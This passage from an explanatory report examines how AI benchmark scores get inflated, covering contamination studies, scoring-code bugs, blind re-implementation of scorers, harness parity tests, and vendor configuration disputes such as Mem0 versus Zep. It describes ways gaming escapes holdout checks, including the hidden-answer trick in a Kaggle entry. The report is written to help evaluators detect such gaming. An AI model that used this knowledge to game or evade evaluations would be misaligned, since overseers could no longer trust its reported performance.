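Only GPT-5's gap, at 2.9 standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would explain. But the two Claude models have an average gap of almost 5 points, and GPT-5's is about 3 points larger, or roughly one standard error. Allowing for tasks that share a codebase would make that difference even less remarkable. Neither Claude model is a clean reference because both may have trained on the public repositories. The figures are consistent with a commercial split that is somewhat harder for every model, but also with similar exposure in all three models. The comparison for Opus 4.6 also assumes that Scale used the same scaffold on both splits.

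Fewer scores are available to compare for newer models. As of 14 September 2026, Scale's public leaderboard for Deng and colleagues' benchmark had no entry for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Dan and colleagues have since tested Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 642 repaired or checked tasks, and the models scored 99.4% and 96.9% respectively. These scores can't be compared with scores on the commercial split because the repairs covered only the public tasks.

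### Eight solved problems on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, two of which are published as samples. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has the problems and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch AI holds back the remaining 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, including five of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

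The model solved 3 of 28 visible problems (11%) and 5 of 20 hidden ones (25%), the opposite of what memorisation would produce. This doesn't prove that OpenAI gained nothing from its access. If the eight solved problems had been split at random between the two sets, five or more would have been hidden ones about 18% of the time. The standard error of the difference is 11 points, so the data can't rule out a true advantage of several points on the visible problems.

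Eight solved problems were also too few to give much chance of detecting gaming. Under the same random assignment, at least seven of the eight would be visible ones about 7% of the time. The result would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if all eight had been visible, which has a probability below 1%. Epoch AI does not give the same breakdown for the other models it tested, so this model's gap cannot be compared with theirs, and the hidden problems may be easier. The result is mildly reassuring about one model, but the benchmark is too small and too hard to establish whether gaming occurred.

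### Gaming that leaves no gap

Training on public items can raise the held-out score as well as the public one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Olmo 3 on half the items of a benchmark, either in their original form or reworded, with worked reasoning from a stronger model. They then tested it on the original items from both halves.

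| Benchmark and training material | Rise on the half used for training | Rise on the other half | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), original or reworded | About 20 points | About 20 points | About 0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles), original | 11.5 points | 6.5 points | 5 points |
| MBPP (short programs), original | 17 points | 2 points | 15 points |
| MBPP, reworded | 9 points | 7 points | 2 points |

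The gap measures only how much more the model gained on items it had seen than on unseen items. On MuSR, an organiser would have found no gap even though scores were inflated by 20 points. Schaeffer and colleagues saw no comparable transfer to changed problems, probably because their tiny models were memorising text from scratch, while Olmo 3 could already reason and was learning from worked solutions.

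Accidental exposure may be enough to cause the effect. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 examples in Olmo 3's training data restate the content of a given test item in different words. Training with duplicates at that rate raised scores on untouched MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in three models. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

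The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, so the models had not become much better at reasoning in general. Comparing related benchmarks is a weak check for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related test, but it can be useful elsewhere. If an update raises a system's public and held-out scores by 20 points but leaves its score on a similar test unchanged, the organiser has reason for suspicion even without a gap between the public and held-out scores.

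A vendor can get the same result without copies of test items by training on the type of task the benchmark uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such training more often. With the same training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only 0.5 points on each test, too little to distinguish from zero.

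Memorisation probably doesn't explain the newer models' original lead on MMLU. When the models had to rate the text of each answer without seeing a list of options, the lead shrank to 0.8 points on the same questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead under that method, but led by 11 to 12 points once the researchers listed the options. The newer models were mainly better at handling the multiple-choice format. A holdout would have missed this because its questions have the same format as the public ones.

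The heavy extra training may have erased some real differences between models, but it did not erase all of them, since models with more training computation still scored higher afterwards. The team also created a similar lead by training copies of some older models on the tasks, and this lead disappeared once the team gave the copies and the originals the same further training. Even a lead that comes from useful practice is poor evidence of better general reasoning.

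Training all models equally before the test is a good remedy when their weights are downloadable, but an organiser can rarely do this with closed models. For closed models, it is more practical to change the answer format or add a related task that vendors did not expect.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

If secrecy protected a benchmark completely, private benchmarks should continue to separate the best models for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this pattern in 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that appear in developers' reports or that researchers often cite. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are too close together to tell apart and are near the highest score that seems achievable. Their index uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of items, n:

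R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the top five are almost level. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the team classes as high. Public and private benchmarks did not differ significantly, either in a direct comparison or in a statistical model that controlled for age, size and other features. The team advises organisers not to rely on secret test sets alone.

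The advice is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Since 29 of the 60 were saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the best possible result for secrecy, the difference would not have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team compared the index values directly, which is somewhat more sensitive, but four benchmarks are still too few to show that secrecy makes no difference.

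The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on the formula for the index. It divides by √n where an ordinary standard error would use n, to stop very large tests from dominating. If the best model scores 92% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is 0.75, which counts as highly saturated. With n in place of √n, the two scores are three standard errors apart and the index is almost zero. When the team used n instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, though their order changed little. The index also does not account for how high the scores are, so a benchmark where the top five models all score 30% would count as saturated too.

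Even solid evidence that private benchmarks saturate as fast as public ones would not prove that the private items had leaked. Akhtar and colleagues point out that models may have mastered the task, which is what a benchmark is meant to encourage. Training on the same type of task would also raise scores on private items. Further tests can help separate these explanations.

| Further test | Real progress | Training on the type of task | Leaked items |
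|---|---|---|---|
| New secret items of the same type | Scores stay high | Scores stay high | Scores fall, unless the training carries over as it did on MuSR |
| The same items in another format | Scores stay high | Scores may fall | Depends on whether the model memorised the answer or the wording |
| A related task that vendors did not expect | Scores stay high | Scores are much lower | Scores are much lower |

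SWE-bench Pro now needs such a test. According to OpenAI, leading models' scores on its public split rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the best score on the repaired tasks is 99.4%. Dan and colleagues blocked internet access and removed the fixes from the files given to the agents, so looked-up answers probably don't explain that score. But the original fixes were public before the models were trained, so the models may have memorised them. New tasks from private codebases, repaired to the same standard, would show how much of the 99.4% depends on exposure to the code during training.

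## Rewriting the scoring code without seeing the original

Comparing public and held-out scores can't reveal a mistake in the scoring code that affects both parts of the test alike. If the code accepts wrong answers from one vendor's system on every item, that system's scores rise on both parts and no gap appears between them. A blind re-implementation by a second team can expose such mistakes.

### What a scoring adapter decides

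A scoring adapter does more than find an answer and compare it with the key. Its rules determine whether "roughly 1,000 m" matches a key of "1 km", and whether to try again or record a failure when a system's server crashes before replying. They also determine whether a partly correct answer earns any marks and how the marks are averaged.

Two groups have measured how much these choices matter. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran 10 models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, varying one setting at a time where they could. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, took outputs other researchers had published and rescored them under different rules. The table gives some of their results, and uses invented figures for choices whose effect can be shown by arithmetic alone.

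| Choice | Two possible rules | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the answer | The output must equal the answer, or only begin with it | 0.3% or 80.0% for the model Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench |
| Normalising it | Compare the raw text, or remove commas from numbers first | 72% or 75%, if 4% of correct answers contain a comma |
| Retries | Record a server error as a failure, or run the item again | 66.5% or about 70%, if 5% of requests fail |
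| Timeouts and missing answers | Count them as failures, or leave them out of the average | 0.2% or 100.0% for Gemma-4 on one CTI-Bench task |
| Partial credit | Pass only gold-medal results, or everything above the median | 13.3% or 34.2% on MLE-Bench, a set of Kaggle contests |
| Averaging | Pool all items, or average the topic scores | 76% or 60%, if 900 items score 80% and 100 score 40% |

Gemma-4 scored 100.0% because the scoring code could read only two of its 1,000 answers. Both were correct, and the code left the other 998 out of the average.

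Such extremes usually come from one model with unusual output. The extraction rule affected eight of the ten models that Berriche and colleagues tested, but the median effect was 1.3 points. Masters and colleagues found that different rules moved scores on HumanEval and GPQA, which have simple answer formats, by only 0.6 and 1.0 points. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, one rule checks the final state of a database and others check the agent's actions. Switching between them moved scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These benchmarks aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose ones with at least two public scoring rules. Still, a second scorer seems most worthwhile where a system produces a patch or a series of actions instead of a one-letter answer.

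### Mistakes that produce plausible scores

Some differences between scorers are reasonable disagreements about what to measure, but others are bugs. For *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 problem reports from the public code pages of 57 evaluation harnesses. They used a language model, checked against human labels, to classify the 16,560 reports about running an evaluation. About 8.3% of these, or nearly 1,400, described code that ran normally but calculated something incorrectly. Among reports about the scoring stage, the share was 25.9%.

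One bug affected intersection over union, a measure that compares the region a model marks in an image with the correct region. The measure divides the overlap by the total area the two regions cover, but the faulty code divided it by the area of the correct region alone. If a model finds 80 of 100 correct pixels and wrongly marks 100 others, the true score is 80/200, or 40%, but the faulty code gives 80%. The program produced no error message, and a user discovered the bug only by comparing its results with those of another implementation.

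In another case, a harness gave a small model's summaries nearly perfect scores until a user noticed that published results were much lower. Counts of problem reports probably understate such bugs, because someone has to doubt a plausible score before reporting it. Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing independently written versions of a metric before release, but they did not test how many bugs this would catch.

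Failed runs can also distort scores without anyone noticing. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models, and found that none reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main score. They also catalogued 37 cases in which two codebases give different success rates, costs or timings for the same or closely matched evidence. For example, LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with one group's code and 48.8 with another's, because the prompts and the answer extraction differed. The 37 cases came from a deliberate search, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such differences occur.

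### How to run a blind rewrite

1. The organiser freezes a written specification. It covers every choice in the table above, along with the prompts, time limits and output limits, and gives borderline answers with the marks they should receive.
2. The second team works without access to the original code, its scores or the people who wrote it. The team sends questions to the organiser in writing, and each reply becomes part of the specification.
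3. The organiser saves the raw outputs of several systems and runs both versions of the scoring code on them. The second team only has to hand over its program, so it never needs to see secret items.
4. The organiser compares the two versions' marks on every item.
5. Reviewers settle each disagreement from the specification, without knowing which version gave which mark or which vendor's system wrote the answer.
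6. The organiser publishes both versions' scores, the number of disagreements and the corrected score.

The specification is usually the weak point. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight benchmarks, and 44 of the 72 could not be reproduced from the documentation alone, so a blind team would have had to guess them. Sometimes the documentation and the code conflict. The CyberMetric paper describes sampling at a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect always picks the most likely word. This difference changed Primus-Merged's score by 40 points and its mark on 274 of 500 questions.

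If the specification doesn't settle a disagreement, neither version is wrong. The organiser should choose a rule before learning which vendor it favours, add it to the specification and rescore every system. The organiser should also keep the results from before these corrections on record, because only the first comparison is blind. Once the second team has seen where its marks differ, it can adjust its code until the differences disappear, even if the original was wrong.

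### A worked example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose a vendor reports a score of 78.0% using its own scoring code. The organiser obtains the 1,000 saved outputs and scores them with a blind re-implementation of that code.

| | Blind version passes | Blind version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's version passes | 735 | 45 | 780 |
| Vendor's version fails | 10 | 210 | 220 |
| Total | 745 | 255 | 1,000 |

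The blind version gives a score of 74.5%. If these were scores from two separate samples of 1,000 items, the difference of 3.5 points would be only 1.8 standard errors, and chance could explain it. But both programs marked the same outputs, so the right comparison is McNemar's test, which uses only the 55 outputs on which they disagree:

z = (45 − 10) / √(45 + 10) ≈ 4.7

If the two versions were equally likely to give the higher score when they disagreed, a split this uneven would almost never happen. The vendor's code is therefore systematically more lenient, and would probably raise scores on new items too.

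The test does not show which version is right, so reviewers have to read all 55 outputs. Suppose they find that 30 of the 45 answers passed only by the vendor's code break the published rule, nine are correct answers that the blind version missed, and six are not covered by the specification. Of the ten answers passed only by the blind version, eight are correct. Adding these to the 735 that both versions passed gives 735 + 9 + 8 = 752 passes, or 758 if the six unclear answers count, so the vendor's true score is between 75.2% and 75.8%.

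Reading individual outputs matters even when the totals agree. If each version had passed 30 answers that the other failed, the two scores would have been identical even though 60 marks were in doubt. Both versions may also be wrong about some of the 945 outputs on which they agree. If reviewers check a random 100 of these and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. Up to about 28 of the marks could still be wrong.

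A programmer who wants to avoid rejecting good answers may accept some bad ones, so a lenient scorer is not proof of gaming. Running both versions on rivals' outputs helps to distinguish gaming from innocent leniency. If the vendor's code adds about 3.5 points to every system's score, the ranking is probably sound, but gaming is more likely if the code raises only the vendor's own score.

### Three ways to compare two versions

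| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring saved outputs | The outputs | Any difference in marking, even on one item | Faults that occurred before the harness saved the output |
| Parity experiment | The model, agent and settings | Differences in prompts, tools, time limits or marking, if they are larger than the variation between runs | Small differences, and faults that both versions share |
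| Full independent run | Only the written specification and the named system | Settings that the vendor did not disclose | The cause of a difference, without further tests |

Re-scoring is exact and takes few resources, so an organiser should start with it. But two scorers can give identical scores to useless outputs. RedSage-Bench's official settings stop a model at its first line break. The model Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning, so it never reached its answer, and any sensible scorer would have marked its empty outputs wrong. When Berriche and colleagues let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 points.

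Re-scoring sometimes reveals signs of a fault elsewhere in the harness. On the benchmark SecEval, the harness limited output to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the scoring code found answer letters in the error messages. A second scorer that rejected error messages would have disagreed on only about seven of the 2,189 questions, but reading any of those seven outputs would have shown that the model had never answered. With the limit raised to 16, it scored 81.4%.

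Of the three comparisons, a full independent run is closest to what a sceptical buyer would do. Another team builds the whole test from the specification, accesses the system as a customer and tries to reproduce the published score. If it can't, the cause may be the prompts, the scaffold, a change to the model or the scoring code, and the organiser will need the other two comparisons to find out which.

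### Parity experiments on ported benchmarks

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the largest set of parity experiments in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. They ported more than 80 benchmarks to Harbor, a common harness for testing agents. For each port, they ran the same agent and model on the original and new versions under matched settings, usually three times each. A port passed if the difference between the two average scores was consistent with their standard errors.

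The published tables give percentage scores for 58 ports under both the original harness and the new one. The two scores differ by 0.5 points or less for half of the ports, and by no more than 2 points for 55 of them. A careful team can therefore move a benchmark to a new harness without changing its average score much. The tables contain only the final results, after the team had debugged and rerun failed ports, so they don't show how often ports go wrong at first.

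Some of the agreement is also weak evidence that the versions match, because the experiments were too imprecise to rule out a difference. The two versions of FrontierCS, a programming benchmark, produced scores of 68.9% and 53.4%, but the experiment used only ten tasks and the difference is about one standard error. On IneqMath, a test of mathematical inequalities, the scores were 50.0% and 52.0%, with standard errors of 1.5 and 0.7 points. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from about −1 to 5 points, and would be wider if it accounted for the standard errors being estimated from just three runs.

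A better rule is to set a tolerance in advance, such as 2 points, and pass the port only if the whole interval lies within it. If the standard deviation between single runs is s, and each side has k runs, the interval extends on each side by

1.96 × s × √(2/k)

With s = 2 points, three runs give a margin of error of 3.2 points, so the port could never pass. Eight runs give a margin of just under 2 points, so the port could pass only if the two averages were almost identical.

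The choice of model also matters. On GAIA2, which tests agents in simulated apps, both versions scored 6.0% in the parity experiment. Human reviewers later examined four GAIA2 tasks and found that in all of them the port never triggered the simulated events that the scoring code was waiting for, so every attempt timed out whatever the agent did. When a model fails 94% of tasks anyway, organisers are unlikely to notice that some have become impossible, so they should include at least one system that solves most of the tasks. The fault may also lie in a part that the experiment never ran, because the experiment used the benchmark's own agent and the port connects other agents differently.

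Parity experiments can't detect mistakes that the new version copies from the old one. Most people who port a benchmark look at the original code as they work, and many of Harbor's ports reuse the original scoring program. Shi and colleagues made eleven corrections to the scoring script of DA-Code, a data-science benchmark, before the benchmark's own reference answers received full marks. They found the errors by scoring those answers. A parity experiment that used the faulty script on both sides would have missed them, because the two sides would have agreed.

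Direct evidence on blind rewriting of AI scorers is thin. None of the four 2026 studies counted the bugs exposed by having a team write a scorer without access to the original. Berriche and colleagues came closest by reconstructing the documented and released versions of each benchmark separately, but the same researchers worked on both. The studies do show that scoring code often contains mistakes and that independent comparison has caught some of them.

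### Double programming in clinical trials

Drug companies have long used a similar method called independent double programming. Before a trial's results are known, statisticians write a plan that defines each outcome and explains how to handle missing data. Two programmers each write their own code to produce the results from this plan, and software compares their figures value by value. The programmers trace each mismatch to a bug or an unclear passage in the plan.

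Rewriting code without seeing the original roughly doubles the programming work, so companies often reserve it for the most important results and use lighter checks elsewhere. A benchmark organiser could likewise rewrite the extraction and averaging code, where mistakes affect every score, and simply review the code that draws charts.

The method's long use shows that it is practical, but not how many errors it catches. It can fail if the second programmer, short of time, looks at the first program to find out why the figures differ and copies its mistake. It can also fail if both programmers misread the same sentence in the plan, because their figures will then match despite the error.

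### Separately written programs that failed together

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

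The programs were very reliable. On average, each failed on about 0.07% of the inputs, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. On some inputs, as many as eight failed.

Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced the failures to their causes. In some cases, several students had made the same logical error. In others, different errors caused failures on the same difficult inputs. The researchers doubted that small changes in working conditions, such as using different programming languages, would do much to prevent such shared failures.

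The difficult inputs for a scorer are oddly written answers, such as those that name two options, give a range instead of a number, or end with a correction. If the specification doesn't mention such answers, two careful programmers may both forget to handle them. Disagreement between their versions is still good evidence of a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that the code is correct than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

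### When both teams use the same coding model

Programmers now write much of their code with AI models, so two teams may give the same specification to the same model. Both are then likely to get code with the same interpretation of an unclear sentence and the same missing cases. Suppose each version marks 2% of 1,000 outputs wrongly. Independent mistakes would coincide on 0.4 outputs on average. If the two versions share half their mistakes, they mark ten outputs wrongly in the same way, and comparing them reveals none of these.

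A coding model can also undo the blinding, because the scoring code of popular benchmarks is public and the model may have learned it during training. A programmer who has never seen the original could ask the model for "a scorer for SWE-bench" and receive something close to a copy. None of the four studies measured how often this happens. An organiser can check whether the new code reproduces odd features of the original that the specification doesn't mention. If it does, it is probably not independent.

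Using models from different companies should help somewhat, but those models may have learned from the same public code. The organiser can also remove the benchmark's name from the specification and have a person write the extraction rules without a model's help. That person is most useful for the difficult replies, because a model can handle the routine ones, where mistakes are easier to spot.

### The hidden answers in a winning Kaggle entry

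A rewritten scorer checks how the organiser marks outputs, but it can't reveal that a system produced them by cheating. In 2019, the Malaysian pet-adoption site PetFinder.my ran a contest on Kaggle to predict how quickly animals would find homes. The winning team received $10,000. Benjamin Minixhofer, another contestant, later helped the site put the winning system into use. While reworking its code, he found that the team had collected answers for the test animals from the site and hidden them in encoded form in an extra dataset that looked harmless. The program used the stored answers for about one animal in ten, which raised its score without making it suspiciously high. Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020.

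A second scorer would have agreed with Kaggle's on every prediction, because the stored answers were correct. Minixhofer found the trick by reading the code, not through a blind rewrite, but a blind rewrite of the entry itself could have exposed it. A programmer rebuilding the system from its written description would have had no reason to include the encoded answers, so the rebuilt version would have scored lower. Comparing the two versions animal by animal would have shown the original doing far better on about a tenth of the animals and much the same on the rest.

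The same approach could expose stored answers in an AI vendor's scaffold, if the vendor describes the scaffold in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Many vendors won't, because they treat the scaffold as a trade secret. An organiser can still require a full description, or an inspection of the code, before listing a vendor on the leaderboard.

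## When a vendor configures its own system or a rival's

A ranking can be unfair even when the scorer is correct. Before scoring, someone has to connect each product to the test and choose its model, prompts, tools, time limits and any product-specific settings. If they set up one product badly, its answers will actually be wrong, and two independently written scorers will both mark them wrong. A parity experiment will also miss the fault if both sides use the same settings.

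The risk is greatest when a vendor sets up a rival's product. The vendor knows its own product well, has little reason to spend weeks learning the other one, and gains from any mistake it fails to notice.

### Mem0's test of Zep

Mem0 and Zep sell memory software for AI agents. A language model retains nothing between conversations, so this software stores facts from past conversations and supplies the relevant ones when the user asks a question. Both companies advertise their scores on LoCoMo, a public benchmark with ten long conversations between pairs of people. Vendors normally use a language model to grade the answers to 1,540 of its questions.

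*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Mem0's own staff, reported 66.88% for the company's standard product and 65.99% for Zep. A second version of Mem0, which also stores the links between people, places and events, scored 68.44%. Giving the model the whole conversation, without memory software, scored 72.90% but took much longer.

The standard product's lead over Zep was 0.89 points, or about 14 questions, so a small configuration mistake could have reversed the order. The paper reports a standard deviation of under 0.2 points for each score over ten runs, but this doesn't rule out such a mistake, because every run would repeat it.

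Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* alleged three mistakes:

1. Mem0 gave both speakers the role of "user" in a structure meant for one user and one assistant. Zep's software may therefore have treated them as a single person whose identity kept changing.
2. Mem0 added the time of each message to its text instead of using the field that Zep provides for it, which could spoil answers about when things happened.
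3. Mem0 ran Zep's searches one after another instead of in parallel. This would make Zep look slower but should not change its answers.

Mem0's paper is consistent with the second allegation, since it describes keeping the timestamps "alongside conversational content". But misplaced timestamps probably don't explain the whole gap between the 65.99% and the 75.14% that Zep later reported for itself, which is about 141 questions. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) counts 321 questions about time in LoCoMo, and Zep got about 158 of them right in Mem0's test. If all 141 extra correct answers were to questions about time, Zep would have had to get 93% of those questions right, up from 49%.

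The paper mentions timing as another possible cause. When Mem0's researchers searched Zep immediately after loading the conversations, it often failed to find the answer, but the same searches worked considerably better several hours later. Chhikara and colleagues treat the delay as a defect, which is fair if an agent needs its memories immediately. But delay is separate from accuracy, so a benchmark should fix the waiting time in advance and report the delay separately.

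### The 84%, 58.44% and 75.14% scores

Zep first claimed 84% for its own set-up. Mem0 replied in May 2025 that it had recalculated the figure as 58.44%, and Zep then changed its claim to 75.14%, according to a summary by the software company Atlan.

The argument was about LoCoMo's fifth category, which has 446 questions. Of these, 444 have no reference answer because the system is supposed to recognise that the conversation doesn't contain one. Tanguturi quotes a co-founder of Mem0 as saying that the score should be the number of correct answers in the first four categories divided by the number of questions in those categories.

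Zep's 84% could have come from adding correct answers in the fifth category without adding that category's questions to the total. A score of 58.44% means 900 correct answers out of 1,540. Adding about 394 correct answers from the fifth category, while still dividing by 1,540, gives 84%. Including the category's questions in the total can't produce that figure. Even if Zep had got all 446 of them right, its score on the full set would have been 1,346 out of 1,986, or 68%. Starting from 75.14% instead, the most it could reach is 81%. Zep acknowledges that it "erred in how we calculated" the score, but doesn't describe the error in its correction note.

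Zep's article and Mem0's formula both exclude the fifth category, so it can't explain the remaining gap of 16.7 points, or about 257 questions, between 58.44% and 75.14%. Differences in the set-up, the prompts or the answering model could all contribute. Mem0's own two figures for Zep also differ by 7.5 points, and the later figure is lower.

An organiser could have used four runs to measure the effect of each of the two alleged errors that affect accuracy: one with both errors present, one with only the speaker roles corrected, one with only the timestamps corrected, and one with both corrected. Everything else, including the delay before searching, would stay the same. An organiser who ran this test now would learn little about the 2025 products, since both companies have changed their software.

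Another rival, Letta, questioned the paper. Its team created the memory system MemGPT but could not work out how Mem0 had loaded LoCoMo's conversations into it. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports that Mem0 did not respond to requests for clarification. Mem0 may never have run MemGPT, since its paper lists the system among "previously benchmarked methods" and appears to reuse older scores. Labelling each figure as measured or copied would have prevented the confusion. Letta then put the conversations in an ordinary file and let an agent search it. Using the small model GPT-4o mini, the agent scored 74.0%, more than either version of Mem0 in the paper.

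### What each company publishes now

The table gives LoCoMo scores from both companies and from Memori Labs, a competitor that puts its own product first with 81.95%.

| Published by | Zep | Mem0 | Whole conversation, no memory software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, 2025 | 65.99% | 66.88% and 68.44% | 72.90% |
| Zep, 2025, after its correction | 75.14% | About 68%, copied from Mem0 | About 73%, copied from Mem0 |
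| Memori Labs | 79.09% | 62.47% | 87.52% |
| Zep, current comparison page | 94.7% | 91.6% | Not given |
| Mem0, 2026 | 94.7%, marked "claimed" | 92.5% | Not given |

The last column is a control because it involves no memory product, so the score should depend only on the answering model, its prompt and the judge. This score still differs by almost 15 points between Mem0's test and Memori's. Some of the rise in both companies' scores since 2025 may likewise come from better answering models or more lenient judging.

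Zep's *Agent memory built for production* says that its comparison with Mem0 uses the same prompts and judge. But its figures for Mem0, a score of 91.6% and an average of 6,956 tokens retrieved per question, are identical to those Mem0 published in April 2026. Zep may have copied them, in which case the conditions match only as closely as Zep followed Mem0's procedure. *LoCoMo*, a page from the competing project Hebb Mind, reports that Mem0's public code does not reproduce the 91.6%, though Hebb Mind used a different judge model. Mem0 says that anyone can run its published test code and settings.

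Old figures also reappear as apparently new evidence. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026) compares Zep's claim of 94.7% with a "third-party" result of 75.1% from ByteRover, another vendor. ByteRover's table also gives Mem0 66.9%. Both ByteRover figures match the companies' own 2025 scores after rounding, so ByteRover may have repeated them without testing either system.

The gap between Mem0 and Zep on LongMemEval, a 500-question memory benchmark, depends on which vendor's figures are used. Mem0 lists itself at 94.4% and Zep at 71.2%. Zep's current page lists Zep at 90.2% and Mem0 at 90.4%, a difference of one question. The 71.2% is an older result with GPT-4o, and Mem0 acknowledges in its April comparison that the two systems did not run under identical conditions.

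Neither company's current lead on LoCoMo is good evidence that its product is better. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, found that the benchmark has errors in its answer key and no standard procedure for running it. *SmartSearch* (2026), a paper on another memory system, deals sensibly with the lack of a standard procedure by comparing LoCoMo scores only when they were produced with the same answering model and judge.

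### How far settings and scaffolds move a score

A vendor can change its own score substantially without changing the product. Mem0 collected six results that Zep had published for different retrieval settings on LoCoMo. They range from 62% to 83%, and the higher scores come from settings that retrieve more material. Anyone comparing Zep with a rival could therefore accurately quote either a favourable or an unfavourable figure.

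*Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026) measured two settings that vendors rarely report. Changing the model that writes the answers moved the score by 2.0 points on LongMemEval. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer conversations, changing the limit on repeat queries moved it by 8.9 points. The system in the paper trailed the best published BEAM score by 7.5 points, and its developers refused to treat the published table as a ranking. They noted that the leader had used a cheaper answering model, so the choice of model can't explain its lead.

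The scaffold, meaning the software around the model, has a similar effect on programming agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which only the scaffold changed.

| Benchmark and model | First scaffold | Second scaffold | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scale's standard scaffold: 45.9% | Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent: 55.4% | 9.5 points |
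| SWE-bench Verified, Grok 4 | SWE-agent, an open scaffold: 58.6% | xAI's own scaffold: 72–75% | 14–16 points |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | A general-purpose scaffold: 34% | SWE-agent: 68% | 34 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.4 | Before automatic tuning: 69.7% | After automatic tuning: 77.0% | 7.3 points |

If both runs of Claude Opus 4.5 used all 731 public tasks, the 9.5-point difference is about 3.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Under Scale's scaffold, the six leading models ranged only from 41.0% to 45.9%. A vendor that compared its score under its own scaffold with rivals' scores under Scale's could therefore appear to have a large lead without having a better model.

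Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, among comparable leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. These cases show that it can, but not how often, because six models from the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores and people tend to publish scaffold comparisons when the difference is large. One of the paper's examples of a reversed ranking is also weaker than it sounds. Adding a search tool reportedly changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but the tool raised models' scores by only 2.1 to 2.2 points. If both models used it, they must already have been within a task or two of each other.

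### OpenAI's o3 and Epoch AI's own test

An earlier case involved different configurations of what appeared to be one model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the FrontierMath problems, when no other model solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%.

Epoch AI offered possible explanations, according to a news report carried by BusinessGhana. OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The problem sets also differed, with 180 problems in the earlier version of the benchmark and 290 in Epoch AI's.

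The new problems are unlikely to explain the whole 15-point difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set kept all the old problems, a system that solved those 45 and none of the new ones would still score 15.5%. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the difference is about four standard errors.

The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested an early version of o3, said the released model was "a different model", tuned for chat, and that every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

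None of this shows that OpenAI invented its score. In December it had said the result came from "aggressive" computing settings, and it had also published a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. But customers could not buy the system that scored 25%. A vendor should state the version, scaffold and cost per problem alongside its launch score, and publish a new score if any of them changes before release.

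### Rules for who configures each system

| Rule | Whom it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each vendor configures its own system within a published budget | Vendors with staff to spare for tuning | The settings may suit the test better than customers' work |
| A neutral party configures every system | Products that work well without expert help, or that resemble the ones the tester knows | An unsuitable set-up can hide real ability |
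| The organiser runs and reports both configurations | Buyers, who can see how much expert tuning adds | At least twice the cost |
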